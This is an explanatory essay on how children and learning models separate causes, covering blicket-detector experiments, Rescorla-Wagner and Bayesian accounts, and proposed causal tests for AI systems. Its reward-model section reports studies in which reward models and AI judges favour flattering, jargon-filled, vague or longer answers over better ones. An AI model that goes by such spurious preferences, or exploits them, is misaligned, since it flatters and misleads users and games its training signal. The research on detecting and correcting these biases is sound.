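and if the same holds when A is absent. In the one-cause task, A was on the box in three trials. B was there in two of them and the box played in all three, so both sides equal 2/3. The equation fails if the blocks trade places. B was on the box in three trials, and in two of these A was there and the box played. The left side is then 2/3 and the right side is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. A therefore matters even with B held fixed, while B doesn't matter with A held fixed. In the two-cause task B does matter, because with A absent the box played for B and stayed silent when empty.

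A child could also pass both tasks by ignoring the trials with two blocks and remembering what each block did alone. This is a crude way of holding the other block fixed, and it works only if each candidate cause sometimes appears alone.

The tasks also don't rule out every kind of associative learning. The Rescorla-Wagner rule adjusts the strength of each block on the box according to the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted from the blocks' combined strength. Suppose music counts as 1 and silence as 0, and each block present gains half the gap. In the one-cause task, A rises to 0.5 on its own trial and B stays at 0. The first joint trial leaves a gap of 0.5, so A rises to 0.75 and B to 0.25, which closes the gap. In the two-cause task, B ends at 0.75. The rule therefore separates the two tasks without representing what would happen if someone took a block away. Gopnik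 and colleagues accept that it fits these results if learning is fast enough.

Other studies have found mixed evidence on how reliable this ability is. Preschoolers expect a block to work by touching the machine, and *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning* reports that they can use new evidence to overcome this expectation. In *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009) showed children objects singly and in pairs on a similar machine. Five- and six-year-olds used what they knew about one object in a pair to discount the other as a cause, but four-year-olds did not.

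### The same comparison in reward models

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. People often choose the longer answer, partly because longer answers often contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a judge that simply preferred longer answers would match 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models' answers. Length is therefore a correlate of quality. Every answer has some length, so researchers can't remove it the way they can take a block off the box. To find out whether a reward model relies on length, they have to compare answers that differ in length but not in quality.

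Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, write the designers' aim as a case of screening off:

R\* ⊥ SP | Q, C.

Q is the question, C the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and SP the spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. In this formula, the true reward R\* is independent of SP once Q and C are fixed. A trained reward model's scores may still depend on SP.

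Several groups have run such tests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The test compared the two rewrites and left out the original so that both texts carried the rewriter's habits. Three people judged each pair, and their majority view was the standard for evaluating four open reward models and three commercial language models, used as judges, on the same pairs.

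On average, the reward models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The disagreement rate is more useful, because rewriting an answer can also change its quality. A vaguer answer is usually worse, while a list can make an answer easier to read. The models favoured lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

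Similar overall rates can also be misleading. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with people on roughly 40% of the pairs because they chose flattery on different pairs. The commercial judges differed from people even in the overall rate, choosing the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time when people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in the four reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These imbalances are modest, but in the test pairs the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

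A correlation like this doesn't show whether the training data caused the bias, but the researchers also changed the data. They took answers that people had rejected, had a language model add one of the features, and retrained the reward models on pairs in which the altered answer lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. With 100 pairs per feature, rises of this size are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. The feature always marks the worse answer in the added pairs, so a reward model could learn a new shortcut, such as penalising lists wherever they appear.

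Srivastava and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on ties. Some of their added pairs differ in one good-making attribute, for example because a language model has made an answer less accurate. For the others, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is then any use, so whatever still distinguishes them should not count, and the reward model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ the function that turns it into a probability of preference, the penalty on such a pair is

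−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ is 0. An attraction of this method is that nobody has to list the spurious features in advance.

With one base model, Gemma-2-9B, the new method reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method for removing spurious features. The new method also beat the earlier one on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should have left the ranking unchanged. But its accuracy fell by about 20% when the texts were reworded, compared with about 22% for the earlier method, so wording still had a large effect on the reward model's rankings.

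Work from 2026 suggests that correlates are hard to remove one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one feature pushes a system trained on the reward towards other features correlated with it. It also cites a case in which balancing answer lengths in the training data more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people want the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* reports that a correction for length backfired on a new set of answers, where one reward model's correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Neither figure controls for answer quality, so part of the correlation may reflect longer answers that were better.

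The cleanest pairs change something that carries no content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bias towards bold text by counting the double asterisks that produce it, and bias towards enthusiasm by counting exclamation marks. An experimenter can add either without changing a word. This is much closer to lifting block B off the box than asking a language model for a vaguer answer is.

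Researchers can also search existing data for pairs of answers in which style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that always favours length would score 0% on these pairs, but one that always favours brevity would score 100%, so researchers can't use the set to detect overcorrection unless they add pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

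### "Can you make it stop?"

Unlike a reward model, which can only give scores, a child can act. In a further experiment with three- and four-year-olds, Gopnik and colleagues tested whether children thought that block A made the machine play, or had merely connected a block, a word and some music. The experimenter put block B on the machine and nothing happened. She replaced B with A, and the machine played. After a few seconds she put B back next to A, and the music continued. Then she asked, "Can you make it stop?"

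In the one-cause version, children removed only A 75% of the time, only B 12.5%, and both blocks 12.5%. In the two-cause version, where B had also started the music on its own, children removed both blocks half of the time. The one-cause version always came first, so during it no child had yet seen that removing a block would stop the music.

That rules out imitation and also trial and error, since the children had not operated the machine before. A child who simply undid the experimenter's last step would have removed B. A child who has only associated A with music can expect music when A goes on, but has no basis for predicting what happens when A comes off. The child also has to assume that the machine runs only while its cause is present. Many machines keep running after the button is released, and a child who thought the box worked that way could fail the test despite knowing that A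 had started it.

The experiment doesn't show how children worked out that A was the cause. A child could compute associative strengths by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, treat them as causal strengths, and still remove A. Backward blocking, in which children learn something about one block from a trial with another, bears more directly on that question.

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel had tested mere association separately in *Detecting blickets* (2000). *Words, kinds and causal powers* (Gopnik and Nazzi, 2003) describes the procedure. The experimenter tried four blocks on the machine, and two set it off. She called one of these a blicket and asked for the other blicket. When the blocks' appearance gave no clue, even two-year-olds tended to choose the other block that had worked. In the control, she held each block above the machine and, for two of them, pressed the machine's top with her hand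 as the music played. These two blocks accompanied the music just as reliably, but the children now chose at random. In a simpler version, 30-month-olds trying to make the machine work picked an effective object 79% of the time, but were at chance in the control.

When a set contained identical-looking blocks with different effects, younger children often chose by looks. Many of them had also misremembered what happened. In a follow-up, three-and-a-half-year-olds wrongly said 46% of the time that the look-alike was a blicket and had set off the machine, compared with 12% for four-and-a-half-year-olds. Such a child may be reasoning correctly from misremembered evidence. An AI test with written evidence can check for this by asking the system what each block did.

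"Make it stop" suggests a test in which an agent has to prevent an outcome it was trained to bring about. A researcher could train a simulated robot to follow the instructions "turn it on" and "turn it off" on many devices, but only ever say "turn it on" for one lamp. Block A lights this lamp and block B does not, and the robot would see each block alone and both together during training. Afterward, the researcher would put both blocks on the lamp and say "turn it off". A robot that has learned what lights the lamp should remove A and leave B. The other devices are the capability control, because a robot that can't turn them off may not understand the instruction.

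The agent in CoinRun couldn't take such a test, because it has no input for requesting the opposite outcome. How to interpret a failure depends on the training data. Removing B is a mistake for this robot because it has seen B fail. If A and B had always been on the lamp together, removing B would show only a bias, like the maze agent's preference for yellow.

### Predicting an effect and acting to produce it

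People often trust what they have done themselves over what they have watched. This is reasonable because if I decide when to press a switch, other possible causes are unlikely to follow the same schedule. Kushnir and Gopnik (2005), in *Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions*, tested whether children reason this way. Block A set off a machine two times out of three and block B one time out of three. In the important trials, A worked both times for the experimenter and failed for the child, while B failed twice for the experimenter and worked for the child. Asked to pick the best block, only 21% of 19 four-year-olds chose A. When the experimenter placed the blocks every time and the machine responded in the same way, 63% chose A.

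In a second experiment, with 36 children aged four and six, the experimenter asked which block had more "special stuff inside", and 33% chose A after the same conflict. Then she plugged in a switch that the children knew could start the machine, and flipped it just as the child put B down. This time 69% chose A. The child's own action and its result were the same as before, so the change can't easily be explained by children finding their own actions more memorable. The children seem to have discounted their own success once they saw another cause that could account for it, though Kushnir and Gopnik say larger studies are needed to confirm this.

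A similar proposed test for an AI agent could use a software fault. The agent restarts a server and the fault disappears. In one version of the log, nothing else happens, and in the other, a colleague installs a fix in the same second. The researcher then reports the same fault on a second server and checks whether the agent's confidence that restarting will work differs between the two versions.

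A learner can predict an effect without being able to produce it. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) showed children a block that slid along a stage, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A wire ran from the base to a toy plane, which then lit up and spun. After four repetitions, the block touched the base again but the plane stayed still. Sixteen of 18 toddlers, aged about two, and 16 of 18 preschoolers, aged about four, looked towards the plane in anticipation, so both groups had learned to expect the effect.

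The experimenter then slid the block to the child and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Among the children who had looked in anticipation, 10 of the 16 preschoolers pushed the block to the base within a minute, but none of the 16 toddlers did. After the experimenter demonstrated most of the movement, 14 toddlers completed it, but none of them then looked at the plane. Including those who needed the demonstration, 14 of the 16 preschoolers made the movement and looked at the plane. The toddlers were interested in the plane, because when the experimenter later showed them that the block could start it, they started it repeatedly.

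Further experiments with toddlers showed what helped. These are the numbers who moved the block and then looked at the plane:

| What changed | Toddlers who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original version) | 0 of 14 |
| A person appeared to move the block throughout most of the demonstration | 13 of 16 |
| The plane was attached directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
| The experimenter said "the block can make it go" and asked the child to "make it go" | 8 of 16 |
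| The same statement, but the child was asked to "turn on the toy" | 10 of 16 |
| The experimenter drew attention to the block without causal words | 1 of 16 |

The groups are small, and Bonawitz and colleagues warn that they did not randomly assign children across experiments. Still, the results help explain why 30-month-olds did so well with the blicket detector. In that task, a person places the block, the block touches the machine, and the experimenter says that blickets make it go, so the child gets all of these aids at once.

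The wording matters for AI tests too. A prompt that says a block "makes the machine go" reveals that the relation is causal. A fairer version, also only a proposal here, would give the system plain records such as "the block touched the base; the plane spun". The researcher would score its predictions on new records, then give it control of the block and ask it to start the plane. Repeating the test with causal wording would show how much the wording affects the results. The models that worked out the right number and then chose option A are not comparable to the toddlers, because training had rewarded them for choosing A.

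### Exploring when the evidence is confounded

A learner can separate two causes without an experimenter's help if it notices the need to. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave 64 preschoolers a red box with two levers. In the confounded condition, the child and the experimenter pressed their levers at the same moment, three times. Each time, a toy duck and a straw puppet popped up in the middle, so the child couldn't tell which lever moved which toy. Children in three other conditions also saw the levers pressed separately, so they could tell which lever moved which toy. The experimenter then put a new yellow box beside the red one and left the child to play for a minute.

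Children usually prefer a new toy, and in two of the comparison conditions they played longer with the new yellow box. In the third, they divided their time about equally between the boxes. Children who had seen only confounded evidence played longer with the familiar red box. Boredom with the red box is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because one comparison condition matched the number of times the toys popped up and another matched the number of trials. Having already had a turn can't explain it either, because in the remaining condition the child never got to press a lever alone.

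Twelve of the 16 children in the confounded condition pressed each lever separately at some point. A good experimenter would do this, but a child pressing levers at random for a minute probably would too. The preference for the red box is therefore better evidence that the children noticed the confounding. Schulz and Bonawitz did not test whether the children learned from what they saw. Most of the children were also visitors to a science museum, where exploring is encouraged.

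An AI version could give an agent the same two boxes and a limited number of moves. Comparing conditions is as necessary here as it was with children, because an agent that acts at random will often operate the levers separately. The agent should spend more moves on the familiar box after confounded evidence than after clear evidence, even though the box is the same. Researchers have tested language models on other exploration tasks, but this exact design is a proposal. It would measure how a system looks for evidence during the test, not what it learned in training.

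## Giving later evidence about one cause and testing the other

The children with the red box could resolve the confounding by pressing each lever separately. A learner that can't experiment has to wait for better evidence, which may concern only one of the candidate causes. Suppose a gardener uses two new fertilisers together and her tomatoes thrive. The next year she uses only the first, and they do just as well. She now has less reason to credit the second, although she has not used it again. Psychologists use the term "backward blocking" for lowering one's belief in one candidate cause after learning that the other produces the effect alone.

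In 2004 David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik used the blicket detector to test whether three- and four-year-olds revise their judgment of one possible cause after seeing evidence about another. The experimenter put blocks A and B on the machine together, and it played. Then she put A on alone. The machine played again in one condition and stayed silent in the other. She then asked whether each block was a blicket.

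The children called B a blicket 31% of the time when A had worked alone and 100% when A had failed. When the experimenter asked them to make the machine go, they put B on it alone 19% of the time if A had worked and 84% if A had failed. They had never seen B on the machine by itself, and they had seen B do the same thing in both conditions, so the difference must come from what they learned about A.

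If A alone fails to set off the machine, B must be a blicket, because the two set it off together, whereas if A alone works, B may or may not be one.

### Two predictions worked by hand

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same strength for B in both conditions. With the learning rate of 0.5 used for the one-cause task, each block gains half of the initial gap of 1 on the joint trial and rises to 0.5. If A then works alone, the gap is 0.5 and A rises to 0.75. If A fails, the gap is −0.5 and A falls to 0.25. B is not on the machine in either case, so it stays at 0.5.

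The Rescorla-Wagner rule's predictions depend on the order of the trials. If A works alone before the joint trial, B ends at only 0.25, as it did in the one-cause task. Psychologists call this forward blocking, and the rule explains it well. The rule has difficulty only with evidence that comes after the joint trial.

A Bayesian learner instead assigns a probability to each of several explanations. Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, assume that the machine plays if and only if at least one blicket is on it, and that each block has the same prior probability p of being a blicket. If p = 1/2, four possibilities are equally likely: both blocks are blickets, only A is, only B is, or neither is.

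The joint trial rules out "neither". B is a blicket in two of the three remaining possibilities, so the probability that it is one rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A then works alone, that rules out "only B" and leaves "both" and "only A", so the probability for B falls back to 1/2. If A fails alone, "only B" is the one possibility left, and the probability for B rises to 1.

In general, if the starting probability is p, the probability for B is 1/(2 − p) after the joint trial. It then returns to p if A works, because A is enough to explain the music in that trial, and rises to 1 if A fails.

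Suppose now that blickets are rare, and each object has a 1/6 chance of being one. The prior probabilities are 1/36 that both A and B are blickets, 5/36 that only A is, 5/36 that only B is and 25/36 that neither is. The joint trial rules out the last possibility, so the probability that B is a blicket becomes 6/11, or 55%. After A works alone, it falls to 1/6, or 17%. If blickets are common, with a 5/6 chance for each object, the probability that B is a blicket is 30/35, or 86%, after the joint trial and 25/30, or 83%, after A works alone.

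| Learner | B after A and B together | B after A works alone | B after A fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner, learning rate 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, p = 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bayesian, p = 1/6 (rare) | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Bayesian, p = 5/6 (common) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1 |

A learner with p = 1/2 would end up undecided about B, but the children usually said it was not a blicket. Tenenbaum and Griffiths therefore have to assume that the children thought blickets were somewhat rare. An experimenter can test this assumption by changing how common blickets seem to be.

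### Rare and common blickets

Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik first showed children a series of blocks of which nearly all, or hardly any, set off the machine. They then repeated the joint trial with two new blocks, A and B, and showed that A set off the machine alone. Four-year-olds were more likely to call B a blicket when blickets had been common. The younger children did not fit the prediction. They called B a blicket 81% of the time after seeing that blickets were rare, compared with 50% when nobody had shown them how common blickets were.

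Tenenbaum and Griffiths describe a version for adults, with "super pencils" in place of blickets. Participants saw 12 objects tested, of which either 2 (the rare condition) or 10 (the common condition) set off a detector. They then rated how likely each of two new objects, A and B, was to be a super pencil. They rated both again after A and B set off the detector together, and again after A set it off alone. Both ratings rose after the joint trial, and rose more in the rare condition because the detector's response was more surprising. After A's solo trial, everyone was certain that A was a super pencil, and the average rating of B returned to its starting level, which was low in the rare condition and high in the common one.

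A person could produce this pattern without weighing probabilities, by reasoning that they have no information about B once A sets off the detector, and then guessing from how common super pencils are. To address this, Tenenbaum and Griffiths ran another experiment in which no object appeared alone. After seeing that super pencils were rare, participants watched A and B set off the detector together, then A and C together.

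For p = 1/6, the Bayesian prediction comes from comparing two possibilities. Either A has the power (prior probability 36/216), or A lacks it and both B and C have it (5/216). The probability for A therefore becomes 36/41, or 88%. For B it falls from 55% after the first pair to 11/41, or 27%, which is still above its starting value of 17%. Participants' ratings moved in the same way. They became fairly sure of A but not certain, and they lowered their rating of B, but not to its starting level. The simple strategy of deducing what one can and guessing the rest doesn't predict this partial change, because the two trials don't prove anything about any single object.

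### Associative rules that revise an absent cause

The original Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain backward blocking, but other associative rules can. In 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed that learners also associate causes that appear together. When A appears alone after the joint trial, the learner expects B and notices its absence. Their rule then changes B's strength in the opposite direction to A's.

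With a learning rate of 0.5 for a block on the machine and −0.5 for an expected block that is missing, both blocks again reach 0.5 after the joint trial. If A then activates the machine alone, A rises to 0.75 and B falls to 0.25. If A alone fails to activate it, A falls to 0.25 and B rises to 0.75. This rule stores only one number for each block and does not compare alternative explanations, yet it reproduces the direction of the children's answers.

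Remembering earlier trials can have the same effect. In *A non-Bayesian Account of the "Causal Reasoning" in Sobel, Tenenbaum & Gopnik*, Musca and Vallabha (2005) used two neural networks, one that learned new trials and another that supplied approximate versions of old ones. They explain the result with a much smaller network that follows the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule but keeps training on the joint trial.

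Suppose A works alone, its strength rises to 0.75, and the learner then recalls the joint trial. The two blocks' combined strength is 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. Each block loses half of this excess, so A falls to 0.625 and B to 0.375. If the learner keeps alternating between the two trials, A approaches 1 and B approaches 0. If A fails alone, the same procedure takes A towards 0 and B towards 1. The rule changes a block's strength only when the block is present, and B counts as present when the learner recalls the joint trial.

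Musca and Vallabha simulated younger and older children by changing how often the reminders appeared. With fewer reminders, new learning overwrote more of the old, and they propose that the same happens in younger children. Their account also explains most of the effect of whether blickets are rare or common. A network trained mostly on trials with music learns to predict music in general, so the later trials produce little prediction error and its prediction for B changes little.

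However, the networks matched the children only in the direction of the effect. After A worked, the networks' responses to B stayed within the plotted range of 0.7 to 1, whereas the children called B a blicket half the time or less. The networks also trained on the same trials up to 10,000 times, while the children saw each one only once or twice. Musca and Vallabha suggest that the children may have rehearsed the trials mentally, but the experiment gave no evidence of this.

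Some error-correcting models predict backward blocking without reminders. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* gives the Kalman filter, a Bayesian extension of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as an example. The filter stores an estimate of each block's strength and how the errors in the two estimates are related. After the joint trial, this relation is negative. If A is stronger than estimated, B is probably weaker, so a later trial with A can change both estimates. Models called "associative" make very different predictions, and backward blocking excludes only the simplest of them.

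### What the children were revising

The original comparison also doesn't show whether children lowered their belief in B at all. B's two scores could differ only because children realised, when A failed, that B must be a blicket, even if they learned nothing from A's success. To find out, an experimenter needs to know what children say about B when they receive no later evidence about A.

In McCormack and colleagues' control trials, two blocks, A and B, set off the machine together, and then an unrelated third block set it off alone. The third block's effect gives no evidence about A or B, so children who understand this should judge the pair as they would have without it. Children show backward blocking if they call B a blicket less often after A sets off the machine alone than after the unrelated block does.

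They first repeated the original comparison, without the new control. Four-year-olds said yes to B an average of 1.15 times out of two when A had worked and 2.00 times when A had failed, much as Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik had found. In a second experiment with the control, these were the average numbers of yes answers about B, again out of two:

| Age and order of evidence | After B's companion worked | After an unrelated block worked |
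|---|---|---|
| 4 years, joint trials first | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| 4 years, single trial first | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| 5–6 years, joint trials first | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 5–6 years, single trial first | 1.13 | 1.57 |

Only the older children discounted B, and they did so to a similar extent in both orders. The ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts discounting only when the single trial comes first. Thirty of the 38 four-year-olds gave answers consistent with saying yes to every block unless they had seen it fail.

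McCormack and colleagues suggest that in the first experiment, the four-year-olds may have thought they had to choose which of the two blocks was the blicket, and so said no to B after saying yes to A. The control trials, in which the pair included no block they had seen work alone, may have discouraged this reading. If so, the 31% in the original study may partly reflect how children understood the questions.

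Children's beliefs about the machine also matter. In *Dancing on the ceiling* (Beaton and Benton, 2024), 26 four-year-olds and 33 five-year-olds saw an animated blicket detector with a meter beside it. Some learned that two blickets fill the meter twice as far as one does. Others learned that the meter never rises above halfway, and the rest received no training. In the test, A and B together filled the meter halfway, and so did A alone.

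This is strong evidence against B if a child expects the effects of blickets to add up, because a second blicket should have raised the meter further. It leaves B undecided if the child expects the meter to stop at halfway. Four-year-olds showed backward blocking only after learning that the effects add up, while five-year-olds showed it in all three groups. An associative model mostly matched the younger children's answers, and a Bayesian model mostly matched the older children's. The groups averaged fewer than a dozen children of each age, but the result shows that when four-year-olds fail this test, it does not necessarily mean they are generally unable to revise their judgments.

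### Adding a third object

Each added object doubles the number of possibilities a Bayesian learner must consider, but an associative learner needs only one more number. In *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, Benton, Kamper and colleagues reasoned that children might therefore rely more on association when a task has more objects. In 2024 they reported two experiments with five- and six-year-olds, using the same kind of control as McCormack.

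In the first, 63 children saw A, B and C set off an animated machine together. They then saw A either work or fail on its own. When A worked, they were less likely to call B and C blickets than their answers in the control trials would predict. When A failed, they did not clearly revise their answers (p = 0.052).

In the second experiment, with 64 other children, two of the three objects went back on the machine together. Benton and colleagues found no sign that the children revised their judgments, whether the pair worked or failed. If A and B fail together after all three have worked, C must be a blicket, so the children missed an inference that requires no guess about how common blickets are. Benton and colleagues attribute this to the children having more information to keep track of.

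The Bayesian model predicts only small changes in some of these conditions. With three objects and a prior of 1/2, the probability for B is 4/7, or 57%, after the joint trial. It falls to 50% if A works alone and rises to 67% if A fails. A study that records only yes-or-no answers would need many children to detect such differences. The children clearly revised after A worked but not after it failed, which is a little odd because the predicted change is smaller when A works.

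Benton and colleagues also compared a Bayesian model with a small connectionist network, which learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The network's typical error was 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for the Bayesian model. The network fitted better in seven of the ten comparisons and the Bayesian model in two, with one tie.

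Much of the network's advantage came from the control trials, where children said yes to nearly everything. In the first experiment, its error on these trials was 0.10, half that of the Bayesian model. On the trials where children could revise their beliefs, both models had an error of 0.19 in the first experiment, and the Bayesian model did slightly better in the second. The network's better overall fit is therefore weak evidence about how children revise their beliefs. Benton and colleagues conclude that children probably use both kinds of process and rely more on association as demands increase.

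### Uncertainty about a cause and a weak cause

The accounts also differ in how they represent uncertainty about B, regardless of whether later evidence makes B seem more or less likely to be a cause. An associative strength of 0.5 could mean that B produces the effect half the time, or that B either always or never produces it and the learner doesn't know which. A single number can't distinguish these, while a Bayesian learner represents them as separate possibilities.

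Carroll, Cheng and Lu (2012), in *Inferential Dependencies in Causal Inference*, used this difference to test adults. Thirty-two undergraduates read day-by-day records of what patients ate and whether they had an allergic reaction. In one record, the patient reacted after eating fruits A and B together, but not after later eating A alone. In another, the patient reacted both times. Participants rated B from 0 (definitely not a cause) to 1 (definitely a cause).

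The average rating of B was 0.77 after A failed and 0.48 after A worked. Fifteen of the 32 participants called B a definite cause after A failed, but none said it was definitely not a cause after A worked. The Bayesian model predicts this imbalance because A's failure proves that B is a cause, while A's success doesn't show whether B is one too. Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule predicts at least as much certainty after A works as after A fails. So does Musca and Vallabha's small network if it keeps revisiting the trial with A and B together, because B's value then falls to 0.

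Carroll and colleagues tested several other associative models and a second set of records, in which fruits could also prevent reactions. None of the associative models predicted all the main results. The Bayesian model ordered the ratings slightly better than Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule (rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.97), but the rule had a smaller average squared error (0.009, compared with 0.026). Carroll and colleagues had fitted the rule's parameters to the data, whereas the Bayesian model had none to adjust. The pattern of certainty is therefore better evidence than the numerical fit, though it comes from university students, not preschoolers.

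A child or machine that passes McCormack's version has used evidence about one cause to change its judgement of another. This rules out the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule applied once to each trial. It doesn't show that the learner considered alternative causal structures, because a negative learning rate or a good memory would be enough to pass. The evidence for Bayesian inference is much stronger if the learner also stays uncertain about B when A works, becomes certain that B is a blicket when A fails, and adjusts to how common blickets are.

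### Why a simple network should not revise B

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is the same as the delta rule, an early method for training neural networks. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, twelve years before Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed theirs as a model of animal learning. The delta rule is a simple case of gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern neural networks by repeatedly changing their weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error.

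To see the connection, let xᵢ be 1 if block i is on the machine and 0 if it is not, and let wᵢ be its weight. The network predicts V = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the actual outcome is λ. If the error to be reduced is ½(λ − V)², then gradient descent with learning rate α changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = α(λ − V)xᵢ.

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. When B is absent, x_B is 0, so B's weight does not change. A network with a single layer and a separate input for each block should therefore not show backward blocking.

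Deeper networks are less predictable, because the blocks can share weights. For example, a network might multiply the two inputs by weights u_A and u_B, add the results, and multiply the sum by a third weight, v. If v is 1 and both u_A and u_B are 0.5 after the joint trial, the network predicts 1 for the pair and 0.5 for either block alone.

Now A works alone. The gap is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.5, u_A rises by 0.25 and v rises by 0.125. The weight u_B stays at 0.5, but the network's prediction for B alone, v × u_B, rises to about 0.56. If A fails instead, v falls to 0.875 and the prediction for B drops to about 0.44. Both changes go in the opposite direction from backward blocking. The network has extended what it learned about A to B, as a person might after learning that one of two similar plants is edible.

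Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that a large network will treat feature B as irrelevant after learning that feature A produces the outcome. The result depends on how the network represents the two features. If it represents them separately, training on one will have little effect on the other. If it represents them together, perhaps because they always appeared together in training, training that changes its reliance on one may change its reliance on the other in the same direction.

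The training procedure can also make a network look as if it had revised its belief about B. Developers often mix old examples with new ones to prevent forgetting, which produces backward blocking in the way Musca and Vallabha describe. Many also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so B's weight would fall during any later training in which B didn't appear, whatever happened to A. An experimenter could mistake this drop for a revised belief unless the experiment included a control in which an unrelated feature earned the reward.

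### Blocking within a prompt

When a language model instead reads about A and B in a prompt, its weights don't change, and the description of the joint trial is usually still available when it reads about A alone. The model can consider both descriptions together, so the order of the evidence need not matter. Whether it considers them together depends on how it learned to use evidence during training.

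*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) examines a small part of this question. Language models use attention to combine information from different places in their input. Some newer designs replace the standard version, softmax attention, with a running memory that they update at each step. Qiao shows that in one of these designs, DeltaNet, the update is identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Simpler designs add each new association to the memory without accounting for what the memory already predicts.

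The experiments concern forward blocking, in which A works alone before the joint trials. Qiao measures it with an index that is 0 if the earlier trials with A make no difference to B and 1 if they prevent all learning about B. For the delta rule with learning rate α and n earlier trials, the index is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.5 and one earlier trial, this gives 0.5, which agrees with the calculation above, where B ended at 0.25 instead of 0.5. With Qiao's settings of α = 0.3 and eight trials, the index is 0.942.

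Qiao then trained small models to recall randomly chosen pairs of cues and outcomes, with no blocking experiments in the training. In one-layer models, the index was 0.084 for delta-rule attention and 0.002 for the simplest additive design. A second measure, which tested B together with another cue that predicted a different outcome, was 0.103 for delta-rule attention and 0.014 for softmax attention.

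The type of attention therefore affected whether later learning took account of earlier learning, though far less in trained models than the formula predicts. These models had only one or two layers and lacked other parts of a normal language model. A large model with softmax attention has many layers and can write out its reasoning, so it may well show blocking even if a single attention layer does not.

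Qiao's equations also suggest that in the backward order, a trial with A alone would leave the response to B unchanged if the representations of A and B don't overlap. In a single delta-rule memory, a new trial changes the response to a cue only to the extent that the cue's representation overlaps with that of the cue shown on the trial. Without overlap, a model with this kind of attention would need other layers to revise its response to B.

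### Rewarding the coin without the wall

The design could also test what an agent learned in its own training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and tested the agent immediately after training. A backward-blocking test would add a stage before that test. After training the agent on the coin and wall together, researchers would reward it for reaching the coin alone and measure whether it pursues the wall less. No one appears to have run this experiment. The closest published work uses the forward order, as in Qiao's study and in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), where a recurrent neural network learned to predict an outcome from one signal before a second signal appeared.

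The original game would not be suitable without changes, because its agent seems to have learned to move right. An open arena would be better, with the coin and a distinctive wall always next to each other but in a different place each time. Direction would then be useless, and the agent would have to use the coin, the wall or both. After this training, researchers would save the agent and continue from identical copies in three ways:

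| Second stage | What earns the reward | Pursuit of the wall, if the agent revises |
|---|---|---|
| Coin works | The coin, with no wall in the arena | Lower than in the control |
| Coin fails | Nothing, although the agent can reach the coin | Higher than in the control |
| Control | A new object, such as a gem, with no wall or coin | No change due to revision |

The wall has to be absent throughout the second stage. If the agent could see the wall and reach it without reward, it would get direct evidence against the wall as the cause and would not need to infer this. The original levels also have to be absent, unless researchers include them in a separate condition to measure the effect of replay.

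The final test arena would have a wall on one side, an equally distant plain surface on the other, and no coin. Freezing the agent's weights would keep it from learning during the test. The main measure would be how often the agent goes to the wall after the "coin works" stage compared with after the control. Both conditions involve the same amount of training and reward without a wall, so weight decay and ordinary forgetting should affect them about equally. The "coin fails" stage is harder to interpret, because an agent that earns no reward may stop pursuing anything.

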